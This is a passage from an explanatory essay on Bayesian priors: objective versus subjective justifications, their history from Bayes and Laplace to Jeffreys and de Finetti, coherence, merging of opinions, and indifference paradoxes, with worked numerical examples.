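# Objective and subjective priors in Bayesian inference, and how priors are justified from external knowledge

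## What a prior distribution is and what the dispute is about

Bayesian inference is an approach to statistics that uses probability distributions to describe what an analyst knows about an unknown quantity, such as the share of a town's people who carry an infection. Before taking new data into account, the analyst needs one such distribution, called the prior distribution, or prior. Bayes' theorem, which follows from the rules of probability, combines the prior with the data to give a second distribution, the posterior. Almost everyone accepts the theorem, but there is a long-running disagreement about where the prior comes from and what justifies using it.

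The answer can affect which medicines reach patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), asks companies to specify and justify the whole prior in the trial's protocol. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment against recurrent gut infection. The main analysis of the final trial also used the results of an earlier, smaller trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

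### Bayes' theorem

For a hypothesis H and data D, the theorem is

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis and P(H | D) its posterior probability. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, counting both the case where H is true and the case where it is false.

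Diagnostic testing is the standard illustration. Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease (the prevalence), that 90% of diseased people test positive (the test's sensitivity) and that 95% of healthy people test negative (its specificity). Out of 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 also test positive. A person with a positive result has the disease with probability 90/585, or about 15%. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the same calculation gives 1,800/2,200, or about 82%. The probabilities differ only because the prior, which here is the prevalence, is higher in the clinic.

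The theorem also has an odds form, which is easier to do in one's head:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is P(D | H) divided by P(D | not H), which is 0.90/0.05 = 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. In the general population, the odds go from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99, and in the clinic they go from 1 to 4 to 18 to 4. Two doctors who agree about the accuracy of the test must both multiply their prior odds by 18, so any remaining disagreement is about the prior. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good on the origin of this odds form of Bayes' theorem. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published it first, without the word "odds", and Alan Turing, whom Good assisted during the Second World War, used it at the codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park.

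### A prior as a stock of earlier observations

Often the unknown is a number that could lie anywhere in a range. The prior is then a curve over that range, and the posterior curve is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. For a proportion θ, such as a prevalence, the arithmetic is unusually simple. If k of n people turn out to be infected, the likelihood is proportional to

θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

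A convenient family of priors, the beta distributions, has the same shape. Beta(a, b) is proportional to θ^(a − 1) × (1 − θ)^(b − 1) and has mean a/(a + b). Multiplying the two expressions only adds the exponents, which gives the beta-binomial rule:

Beta(a, b) prior, with k successes in n trials → Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior

The parameters a and b act like the numbers of successes and failures in an imaginary earlier sample of size a + b. The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is an average of the prior mean and the observed share k/n, with weights a + b and n.

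If 3 people in a sample of 10 are infected, the flat or uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 alike, leads to the posterior Beta(4, 8), with mean 4/12 = 0.33. The prior Beta(20, 80) represents an expectation that prevalence is near 20%, held as firmly as if it were based on 100 earlier observations. It leads to Beta(23, 87), with mean 23/110 = 0.21. The second posterior is also narrower, with its central 95% running from about 0.14 to 0.29, compared with about 0.11 to 0.61 for the first. The table adds two other samples and a third prior, Beta(½, ½), which comes from a rule proposed by Jeffreys.

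| Prior | Posterior mean, 3 in 10 | Posterior mean, 0 in 10 | Posterior mean, 300 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Beta(20, 80) | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The choice of prior hardly matters with 1,000 observations but matters a great deal with 10. When nobody in the sample is infected, even the two priors that are supposed to carry little information give estimates that differ by a factor of almost two. *Inferential Models* (Liu, 2026) uses the same pair to show that formal priors diverge near 0 and near n successes. The FDA guidance also warns that, although data usually overwhelm a prior of this kind, the prior can change the estimate substantially when the data carry little information about the quantity being estimated.

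### Where a prior can come from

An analyst could arrive at a Beta(20, 80) prior in several ways. The health department may have surveyed 100 people in the same town last year and found 20 infected. (Even a prior made from data depends on an earlier prior. Strictly, the survey turns a flat prior into Beta(21, 81), which is nearly the same curve as Beta(20, 80).) Or records from many similar towns may show prevalences that average 20% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, which is the spread of Beta(20, 80). Or a doctor who has worked in the town for years may judge that about a fifth of the population is infected. The survey and the town records are external data, while the doctor supplies personal judgement. Beta(1, 1) usually comes from a formal rule that picks the distribution from the structure of the problem and gives the same result for every analyst. Bayes' theorem treats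 all of these priors alike, so the mathematics cannot show whether a prior was justified.

Philosophers call this the problem of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates it with a hundred observed ravens, all of them black. An observer who started with a flat prior on the share of black ravens now gives the next one a 101/102 probability of being black, while an observer who was certain from the start that each raven's being black is like an independent toss of a fair coin still gives it 1/2. Both observers are coherent, meaning that their credences (degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1) obey the rules of probability. Subjective Bayesians hold that a person may adopt any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which means roughly that people should spread their credence evenly unless they have a reason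 not to.

Statisticians make a similar distinction. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026), the objective tradition uses formal rules to determine the prior from the problem alone, while the subjective tradition allows any distribution. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes a subjective prior as one that comes from expert knowledge, and an objective prior as a formal tool that makes it possible to apply Bayes' theorem.

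### Two senses of "objective"

A prior based on last year's survey does not fit easily into that division. It does not come from a formal rule, but calling it somebody's opinion seems wrong too. The difficulty arises because "objective" has two conflicting senses.

In one sense, a prior is objective when it excludes outside knowledge. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, applies the label to priors that "appropriately reflect a lack of subjective information". Such priors are usually called noninformative, and the FDA describes them as using no external information by design. By this standard, Beta(1, 1) is objective but Beta(20, 80) is not, no matter how good the survey it is based on.

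In the other sense, a prior is objective when external facts support it. Gelman and Hennig (2017), in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics*, list "correspondence to observable reality" as one thing people want from objectivity, and they note that in many applications analysts estimate the prior from recorded frequencies. This standard reverses the earlier classification, so Beta(20, 80) is now objective because the town records support it, and Beta(1, 1) is not because it corresponds to nothing anyone has observed.

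The statistician R. A. Fisher (1930) distinguished the two cases in *Inverse Probability*. He wrote that if chance has drawn the population under study from a "super-population" whose make-up we know, the prior is a frequency like any other, and the calculation is "a perfectly direct argument". If we do not know the super-population and make the prior constant because of our ignorance, the choice is "just as arbitrary as any other could be". Fisher was one of the most damaging critics of Bayesian inference, yet on this account he would have accepted a prior taken from good records of many towns, provided that the new town was in effect a random draw from them.

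Much of the dispute over priors depends on what people mean by "objective". A regulator may reject a survey-based prior because it brings in outside information, while a scientist may reject a flat prior because no outside information supports it. They don't contradict each other, because they are using different senses of the word. Gelman (2024), in *Bayesian inference with informative priors is not inherently “subjective”*, argues that building a prior from background information is no more subjective than choosing a statistical model. Liu argues that formal priors are useful but should not be called objective, and that an analyst with no real prior information should use a method that doesn't need a prior.

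Even when the meaning of the word is clear, someone still has to decide what to do when no records exist and, when they do exist, whether this patient or town belongs with the ones on record.

### How the dispute arose

Both senses already appear in the founding document, *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, which Thomas Bayes left among his papers and his friend Richard Price sent to the Royal Society in 1763. Bayes wanted to find the probability that an event's underlying chance lay between two limits, given how often the event had happened and failed. He imagined a table on which someone throws a ball to fix an unknown position, then repeatedly throws a second ball and counts how often it lands to one side of the first. The first ball is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table, so the constant prior here is a physical frequency. Aldrich (2008) notes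 in *R. A. Fisher on Bayes and Bayes’ Theorem* that Fisher considered this case legitimate but trivial.

Bayes added a separate note on events that do not involve a table. He reasoned that if we know nothing about an event, we have no grounds to expect one number of successes more than another. A constant prior gives this result. In ten trials, each of the eleven possible counts, from 0 to 10, has a probability of 1/11. *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data* (2025) takes this as evidence that Bayes meant his prior to be neutral rather than a statement of belief.

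Pierre-Simon Laplace arrived at the method independently in 1774 and gave it much wider reach. He made the posterior proportional to the likelihood, which amounts to using a constant prior. From this he derived his rule of succession, under which the probability of another success after k successes in n trials is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 3 successes in 10 trials, this gives 4/12, the same as the Beta(1, 1) answer in the table. The method later became known as inverse probability because it is used to reason backwards from effects to causes.

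George Boole, John Venn and George Chrystal attacked inverse probability in the nineteenth century, both for resting priors on indifference and for being incompatible with objective probabilities. People kept using it because, as Fienberg explains, nobody had a systematic alternative. Some users modified it. Karl Pearson, who ran the leading statistical laboratory in London, wanted past experience to help determine the prior, though by Jeffreys's account he seldom applied the principle. Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, examined the writings of the period and found that inverse methods, at least in modified form, stayed respectable until the 1920s, when Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed them. Fisher later attributed the method's decline to Boole, Venn and Chrystal.

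In 1925 Fisher dismissed inverse probability altogether, as a theory "founded upon an error". His main objection was that a constant prior depends on how one writes the problem down. A flat prior on θ gives probability 0.5 to values of θ below one half, while a flat prior on θ² gives those same values 0.25, yet someone ignorant about θ is presumably also ignorant about θ². The objection is serious for constant priors in general, but it may not apply to Bayes's own argument, which concerns the number of successes and not the scale used to measure θ. Aldrich reports that two modern historians defend Bayes on this ground. Competition probably did more harm to inverse probability, because Fisher's likelihood methods, and the tests and confidence intervals of Neyman and Egon Pearson, needed no prior.

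Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, kept the older method and repaired it. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) treats probability as a reasonable degree of belief. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2008) explains that the book also gives a general principle for deriving a noninformative prior from the statistical model, and that this prior does not depend on the choice of scale. Ernest Lhoste had published similar priors in a French artillery journal in 1923, but his work was forgotten. Jeffreys now counts as a founder of objective Bayesian analysis, though Robert, Chopin and Rousseau suspect in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the words "objective" and "noninformative" may not suit the statistics of the mid-1930s.

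In the same decade, Bruno de Finetti, in Italy, took the opposite view. He held that objective probabilities do not exist and that a probability is one person's degree of belief, constrained only by coherence. He also showed that a person who regards the order of a set of observations as irrelevant (a judgement he called exchangeability) will reason as though they had a prior. L. J. Savage built on these ideas in the United States in the 1950s, and the adjective "Bayesian" came into common use during that revival.

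Berger and Fienberg disagree about this history. Berger says that objective Bayesian methods were used successfully for almost two hundred years before the subjective school became influential. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it Make Sense to be an “Objective Bayesian”?*, replies that neither Bayes nor Laplace chose a prior to meet the demands of objective science, and that Laplace defined probability as degree of belief.

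## Priors as personal judgement: coherence, exchangeability and convergence

De Finetti believed there was no single correct prior. If one doctor gives a new patient a 5% chance of having a disease and another says 40%, both can be reasonable, so long as each doctor's credences are coherent. Savage shared this view, as did the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not to be confused with Harold Jeffreys). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey compared coherence to logical consistency. Logic can show people that their beliefs contradict each other, but it doesn't supply their premises. On this analogy, the rules of probability don't supply anyone's priors either.

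### Coherence and the Dutch book

The usual argument for coherence treats a credence as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a person with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation. If the proposition is that a patient has an infection, this person will buy both tickets in the table.

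| Ticket | Patient infected | Patient not infected |
|---|---|---|
| "$100 if infected", bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| "$100 if not infected", bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 |

The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the buyer loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but certain to lose money together is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and de Finetti used the idea to argue that credences should obey the rules of probability, since anyone whose credences break those rules is open to a Dutch book.

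A bookmaker cannot guarantee a profit against a doctor with credences of 0.75 and 0.25, or against one with credences of 0.01 and 0.99. The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer one coherent prior to another, however far apart they are.

The betting argument has weak points even as an argument for coherence. Someone who hates gambling may refuse a cheap ticket on a proposition they firmly believe, so credences and betting prices can differ. Losing money also seems the wrong kind of reason for changing one's beliefs. In 1998 James Joyce offered an alternative based on accuracy. Suppose we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. Credences of 0.75 that the patient is infected and 0.30 that the patient is not have a total error of 0.1525 if the patient is infected and 1.0525 if not. The coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275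 has errors of 0.15125 and 1.05125, which are slightly lower in both cases. But no coherent pair has a lower error than another coherent pair in both cases, so this argument doesn't select a prior either.

A related Dutch book argument supports Bayes' theorem as a rule for changing one's mind. If someone announces in advance how they will revise their credences after each possible result, and the announced rule differs from Bayes' theorem, a bookmaker can guarantee that they lose. Goldstein, in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, accepts the mathematics but thinks it proves less than people suppose. By the time the data arrive, the person may have read new papers or thought harder about the problem, and the argument doesn't require them to ignore what they learned. Goldstein cannot recall a non-trivial Bayesian analysis that followed the official procedure exactly. He suggests treating today's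 conditional probability as a forecast of tomorrow's judgement, with an error that one expects to average zero.

### Exchangeability: from parameters to observable outcomes

De Finetti rejected objective probabilities, but a prior on θ, the chance that a person drawn from the town is infected, looks like an opinion about one. His solution, in *La prévision* (1937), starts from opinions about things that people can observe.

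Imagine testing the town's people one after another. A doctor regards the results as exchangeable if the probability of any particular sequence depends only on how many infections it contains. Infected, healthy, healthy is then exactly as probable as healthy, healthy, infected. De Finetti's representation theorem applies when the doctor makes this judgement about a sequence that could continue without end. There is then exactly one distribution over θ, here written as a curve f(θ), such that every sequence of n results with k infections has the probability

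P(sequence) = ∫ θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k) × f(θ) dθ

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The first part of the expression is the familiar likelihood, and f occupies the place of the prior. In the description given by Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, exchangeable beliefs are mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The doctor need not believe that the town contains any such coin. A doctor who has exchangeable opinions about patients will make the same forecasts as someone who believes in a fixed, unknown θ and has the prior f over it. The curve f is also the doctor's opinion about the share of positive results in a very long run of tests.

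This lets us translate a prior into forecasts. A doctor with the prior Beta(20, 80) gives the first person tested a 20% chance of being infected. If that person turns out to be infected, the forecast for the second rises to 21/101, or 20.8%. A doctor with the prior Beta(2, 8) also starts at 20%, but one infection raises the next forecast to 3/11, or 27%. The two priors have the same mean but differ in firmness, which is how far one result would move the next forecast. Someone who has never thought about distributions over θ can still say how much a single positive result would change their expectations.

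The theorem does not hold for finite sequences, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes. Suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and we draw both. White then black is as probable as black then white, so the draws are exchangeable, but we can't draw the same colour twice. No mixture of coins behaves this way, because any coin can land on the same side twice.

Exchangeability is a judgement that coherence does not require. A doctor who thinks an epidemic is growing expects more infections late in the sequence than early, and so has good reason to treat the order as relevant.

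### Tea tasting and extrasensory perception

Goldstein uses two experiments to show what prior judgement adds. Joan claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. An experimenter prepares ten cups, tossing a coin to decide the order for each, and Joan is right about nine. Harry claims to have extrasensory perception (ESP) and tries to forecast ten tosses of a fair coin. He is also right nine times.

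A standard significance test treats the two results identically, because each person would have a probability of 11/1,024, or about 0.011, of getting nine or more answers right by guessing. Goldstein is nevertheless fairly convinced about Joan and unconvinced about Harry.

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability that the person is guessing and, in case they are not, a prior for their success rate θ. Suppose that anyone with a real ability has a success rate somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. Then

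P(9 of 10 | guessing) = 10 × (1/2)^10 = 0.0098

P(9 of 10 | ability) = ∫ 2 × 10 × θ^9 × (1 − θ) dθ = 0.181

with the integral running from 0.5 to 1. The ratio of the two, about 18.5, is the Bayes factor. It multiplies the prior odds just as the likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test does, and it happens to be close to the factor of 18 for the test in the earlier example. Someone who gave Joan a prior probability of 1/2 of having the ability should now give her 18.5/19.5, or about 0.95. Someone who gave Harry's ESP one chance in a million should now give it about 0.00002.

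On the second prior, Harry would need 24 correct forecasts in a row before ability became more probable than guessing. Even then an observer might not believe in ESP, because Harry could be cheating or the coin could be biased. Goldstein recommends giving these explanations their own prior probability. Suppose it is one in a thousand, with the same spread of success rates as for ESP. Each correct forecast then raises the probability of these explanations and the probability of ESP by the same factor, so they stay a thousand times as probable as ESP. After 24 correct forecasts the observer is about 99.8% sure of cheating or a flawed experiment and gives ESP roughly one chance in a thousand.

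Goldstein had used the ESP case in teaching because he thought the contrast was obvious, until he discovered that some of his students found it perfectly reasonable that Harry might have such powers. A student who gives Harry's powers a prior probability of 1/2 is coherent and ends with a posterior of 0.95. For public disputes, Goldstein advises reporting the posteriors that follow from all the reasonable priors in the scientific community, and calling a case proven only if the evidence would convince people whichever of these priors they hold. This is sensible, but restricting the set to reasonable priors excludes some that coherence allows.

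### Does anything go?

Critics have long complained that subjective Bayesians cannot exclude absurd priors. Titelbaum (2022), in *The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism*, quotes an example that the philosopher Patrick Suppes gave in 1955. A man has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and has never had rotten ones. With no other information, he assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grapes being rotten this time. Suppes thought this unreasonable but found nothing in Savage's axioms or his own that forbade it.

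D. H. Mellor gave the example of Othello, who has become so jealous that whatever Desdemona says makes him more suspicious. Mellor concluded that Bayesianism is at least seriously incomplete. Coherence restrains Othello a little, because his present credence in her guilt must be an average of the credences he would have after each thing she might say or leave unsaid. Those credences therefore cannot all be higher than his present one, but the replies that would reassure him may be ones she would never give.

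Other coherent priors prevent learning altogether. The observer who treated each raven as the toss of a fair coin had such a prior. It can look even-handed because it gives the same probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten test results. Exchangeability allows this prior, but a person who regards an unending sequence as exchangeable cannot coherently take one infection as a sign that the next is less likely. Under the representation theorem, the probability that the second person is infected, given that the first one was, equals the mean of θ² divided by the mean of θ. This ratio is never smaller than the mean of θ.

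In reply, Titelbaum says that a person's credences depend on both their evidence so far and their standards for responding to evidence. These standards may come from accepted practice in a discipline or a considered view about how much weight simplicity deserves, rather than from whim. He adds that a subjective Bayesian can accept further rules, such as respecting known frequencies and chances, and can then condemn the man with the grapes like anyone else. He can say this only because he counts anyone who permits more than one prior as a subjective Bayesian. Those who hold that every coherent prior is permitted would have to give up that view to accept the further rules.

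### Do opinions merge?

A defender of the stricter view can argue that odd priors do little harm because shared evidence eventually overwhelms them. For example, if one doctor starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior and another with Beta(8, 2), their posterior means differ by 6/(10 + n) after n shared observations, whatever those observations are. The difference is 0.6 at the start, 0.055 after 100 observations and 0.006 after 1,000. Savage proved more generally in 1954 that, under repeated sampling, two people's credences will almost certainly approach the truth, and therefore each other, if both rule out the same possibilities at the outset and neither rules out the truth.

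David Blackwell and Lester Dubins extended the idea far beyond simple sampling in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything that might happen, and measure their disagreement by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the two people must keep receiving the same evidence, and it must eventually settle every question at issue. Second, P must be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that P gives probability zero to every event that Q does. The person with probabilities P then assigns probability 1 to the disagreement shrinking to nothing. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that absolute continuity must hold in both directions for both people to assign probability 1 to this. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved another very general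 version in 1982, for hypotheses and evidence expressed in a formal language.

Both conditions can fail in ordinary cases. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) gives the example of a coin whose tosses can reveal its bias but not whether it is a nickel or a dime. Likewise, if trickery and ESP would produce the same pattern of successes in Harry's forecasts, two observers who disagree about which is more likely will go on disagreeing however many tosses they watch.

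In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality does not require absolute continuity, and that assuming it means assuming a great deal of agreement from the start. P can always be split into a share δ that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a share 1 − δ that conflicts with Q completely. They prove that when absolute continuity holds only in part and the evidence is shared and complete, P gives probability δ to eventual agreement and 1 − δ to disagreement that grows to the maximum of 1.

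The prior used for Joan is an example. One observer gives probability 1/2 to pure guessing, a success rate of exactly 0.5, and spreads the other half evenly over the rates from 0.5 to 1. A second observer spreads all the probability evenly over that range and so gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.5. Here δ is 1/2, and the first observer should consider agreement and permanent disagreement equally likely, while the second is certain that they will agree.

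John Earman considered defending the shared zeros that merging requires on the grounds that agreement about what to rule out may be part of what makes a group of people a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this would make the condition true by definition and would not show whether real researchers satisfy it. Earman was sceptical of the theorems, and complained that "almost surely" sometimes "serves as a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". In Savage's sampling cases, probability 1 can refer to objective chance, so outsiders have some reason to trust it. In the more general theorems, as Titelbaum points out, it refers only to the credences of the people whose priors are being studied, so their certainty that they will reach the truth does not guarantee that they will.

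Belot argues that this makes Bayesians arrogant. Suppose a Bayesian sees the digits of an endless binary sequence one by one and has to judge whether they encode a rational number. The Bayesian must be certain of reaching the right answer, yet every prior would fail on infinitely many sequences. Priors that are open-minded in Belot's sense would fail on typical sequences.

Huttegger defends convergence in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*. He argues that infinite sequences are only idealisations of very long finite ones, since no one observes an infinite sequence, and that nobody disputes that someone who has observed all of a finite sequence knows the truth about it. He also denies that Belot's measure of what is typical should determine anyone's probabilities. His defence answers the charge of arrogance well, but it relies on finite evidence, where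 the merging theorems are least useful. In *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (2015), Huttegger studies merging when people are unsure of the evidence. Nielsen and Stewart note that his results include conditions under which opinions merge and cases in which disagreement persists.

Someone with a sceptical enough prior can remain unconvinced by any finite amount of evidence. Leaving trickery aside, a person who starts with odds of about 133 million to 1 against Harry's ability will still be 99% sure that he is guessing after 24 correct forecasts. Shared evidence can even increase disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart describe two polling experts forecasting an election between two parties, each with two possible candidates. When they learn who has won the primaries, the first expert's credence that the first party will win the election falls from 5/12 to 1/3, while the second expert's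 rises from 7/12 to 2/3. The first expert thinks that party has chosen its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one. The two doctors who both multiplied their odds by 18 could not diverge like this, because they agreed about the accuracy of the test, whereas the experts disagree about what the evidence indicates.

The general theorems assume countable additivity, a rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many separate possibilities. De Finetti rejected this rule because of an imaginary fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Each ticket must have probability zero, but some ticket is certain to win, so the separate probabilities don't add up to the total. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* makes clear that Savage's own result doesn't need the rule. De Finetti did not claim that evidence would end disagreement. He thought that rich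 experience explains why people often come close to agreeing, and that "discordant opinions are always legitimate".

### Priors of zero

No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis with a prior of 0. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a doctor who is certain that a patient does not have a disease starts with odds of 0. Each positive test multiplies the odds by 18, so they are still 0 after a hundred positive tests. Evidence can't change a prior of 1 either, because the alternative then has a prior of 0.

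An analyst can assign zero prior probability to a possibility without noticing. The prior for Joan, for example, gave no probability to success rates below 0.5. Suppose she tastes 100 cups and gets every one wrong. She can clearly tell the two kinds apart and has merely swapped the labels. But with a prior probability of 1/2 that she has the ability, the calculation gives a probability of 101/102, or about 99%, that she is guessing, because the prior excluded the correct explanation.

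One proposed remedy is the norm of regularity, which requires a credence above zero in every logically possible proposition. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony supported it in 1955 with a weaker kind of Dutch book. A person with zero credence in something possible would regard it as fair to give away a ticket that pays the holder $100 if it happens. They cannot gain from this and might lose $100. But regularity is impossible to satisfy with ordinary numbers when θ can take any value from 0 to 1, because only countably many of those values can have positive probability. Even the flat prior gives zero probability to θ being exactly 0.5. Huttegger observes that a prior that is open-minded about some possibilities has to be closed-minded about others.

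Belot reports a theorem that David Freedman proved in 1963 for repeated trials with a finite number of possible outcomes. The posterior will converge on the true value with probability 1 if the prior gives some probability to every range of values around it, however narrow, and will not if the prior gives zero to some such range. For a proportion, the flat prior meets this condition, but Joan's does not. When the number of possible outcomes is infinite, the condition is no longer enough, and typical priors do not lead to the truth for typical hypotheses.

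### Can one body of evidence permit more than one prior?

Subjective Bayesians are permissivists, who think the same evidence can permit different credences. Opponents of permissivism defend uniqueness, the view that any body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences. Matthew Kopec and Titelbaum surveyed the debate in 2016. Objective Bayesians need not accept uniqueness, because they can hold that extra norms narrow the choice of prior without reducing it to one. The Encyclopedia counts the physicist E. T. Jaynes among the objective Bayesians who are not committed to uniqueness, which is surprising because, in a passage Titelbaum quotes, Jaynes demands that two people with the same relevant information assign the same prior.

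Titelbaum associates one argument against permissivism with Roger White's 2005 work. If the evidence permits several priors, a person who dislikes their conclusion could apparently switch to a prior that leads to a more agreeable one. Titelbaum replies that updating by Bayes' theorem rules this out, because a person who always updates that way behaves as if they had kept one set of standards throughout. This reply depends on an obligation to update by Bayes' theorem, so Goldstein's doubts about the Dutch book argument count against it. It also doesn't explain why a doctor should trust their own prior more than a colleague's if both are equally rational.

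Whether permissivism is true affects what people should conclude from a disagreement. If uniqueness is true, two doctors who have the same evidence and different credences cannot both be right, and each has some reason to look for a mistake. Nielsen and Stewart argue that on the Bayesian view there may be no mistake. In *Change My View*, Freeborn (2026) argues that effective persuasion has to bring people's background assumptions together, because shared evidence can rationally divide people who interpret it using different assumptions. He compares his model with 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds.

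How much freedom permissivism leaves a person depends on what else they accept. Two permissivist doctors who know that 20% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and know nothing else about the next patient, will both start at 20% if they agree that credences should follow known frequencies. Nobody has a comparable frequency for people with ESP, so the student who ends at 0.95 and the sceptic who ends at 0.00002 cannot settle their disagreement this way.

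## Priors from symmetry: indifference, invariance and maximum entropy

Objective Bayesians think that reasoning can narrow the choice of prior even when nobody has recorded a relevant frequency. Their oldest tool is the principle of indifference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in two versions. The evidential-symmetry version requires equal credences in two propositions if a person's total evidence supports neither more than the other. The insufficient-reason version requires equal credences if the person has no sufficient reason to be more confident of one than of the other. Someone who knows only that a die has six similar-looking faces should therefore give each face a probability of 1/6. A subjective Bayesian would allow this prior but not require it.

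To apply the principle of indifference, we need a list of alternatives, and different lists can lead to very different priors. Suppose a doctor tests ten patients and the first nine are positive. If she followed Bayes in treating every possible number of positive results as equally likely before testing, she will give the tenth patient a 10/11 chance of testing positive. If she instead treated all 1,024 possible sequences of results as equally likely, she will give the tenth patient a 1/2 chance. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered both kinds of prior when he tried to base probability on logic. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010), in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*, note that only the first prior allows learning from experience.

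### The square with an unknown side

Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 cm. What is the probability that it is shorter than 2 cm?

| Quantity spread evenly | Whole range | Part with side under 2 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of side | 1 to 4 cm | 1 to 2 cm | 1/3 |
| Area | 1 to 16 cm² | 1 to 4 cm² | 3/15 = 1/5 |
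| Logarithm of length | log 1 to log 4 | log 1 to log 2 | 1/2 |

A square's side is under 2 cm exactly when its area is under 4 cm², so a coherent person must give both the same probability. The Encyclopedia adapted the square example from *Indifference*, in which van Fraassen describes a factory that makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. The probability of an edge under 1 cm is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether we spread probability evenly over edge length, face area or volume. Such puzzles are versions of Bertrand's paradox. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a series of them in 1889. Fisher's complaint about flat priors on θ and θ² comes from the same problem.

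The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in 2010. It requires equal credences only after we have judged that our evidence is symmetric, and White argued that at least one of these judgements in the paradox must be wrong. The judgements conflict even before we assign any credences. If the evidence supports equal intervals of length equally, it supports "1 to 2 cm" and "2 to 3 cm" equally, which in terms of area are "1 to 4 cm²" and "4 to 9 cm²". If it also supports equal intervals of area equally, it supports "1 to 4 cm²" and "4 to 7 cm²" equally. It must then support "4 to 9 cm²" no more than "4 to 7 cm²", although the wider range includes all of the narrower one.

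White's reply blames the judgements we feed into the principle rather than the principle itself, but it doesn't tell us which judgement to give up. Someone who wants a prior for the square still needs a reason to prefer length, area or something else. *Impermissive Bayesianism* argues that the defence fails. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, draws the more radical conclusion that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. In Norton's account, an ignorant person has the same degree of belief in any uncertain outcome as in each of its parts, so the result that seemed absurd for "4 to 9" and "4 to 7" is what we should expect from ignorance. This account is consistent, but it provides no prior for Bayes' theorem.

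### Making the unit irrelevant

The third row of the table comes from a different idea. If we really know nothing about the scale of the square, it shouldn't matter whether we measure it in centimetres, inches or some unit of our own. Let M(a, b) be the weight that a prior gives to lengths between a and b. Changing the unit multiplies both numbers by some factor k, so we require

M(a, b) = M(ka, kb) for every positive k

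Taking k = 2 gives M(1, 2) = M(2, 4). The two intervals have equal weight and together cover the range from 1 to 4 cm, so the probability of a side under 2 cm is 1/2. Areas give the same answer, because multiplying by 4 turns the interval from 1 to 4 cm² into the one from 4 to 16 cm².

The requirement also fixes the rest of the prior. The weight from 1 to km is the weight from 1 to k plus the weight from k to km, and by the requirement the second weight equals M(1, m). So M(1, km) = M(1, k) + M(1, m). The smooth functions that turn multiplication into addition this way are logarithms, so M(a, b) is proportional to log b − log a, and the prior density at length s is proportional to 1/s. Over all positive lengths this prior is improper, because the infinitely many intervals from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on all have the same weight. It gives definite probabilities here only because we know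 that the side is between 1 and 4 cm.

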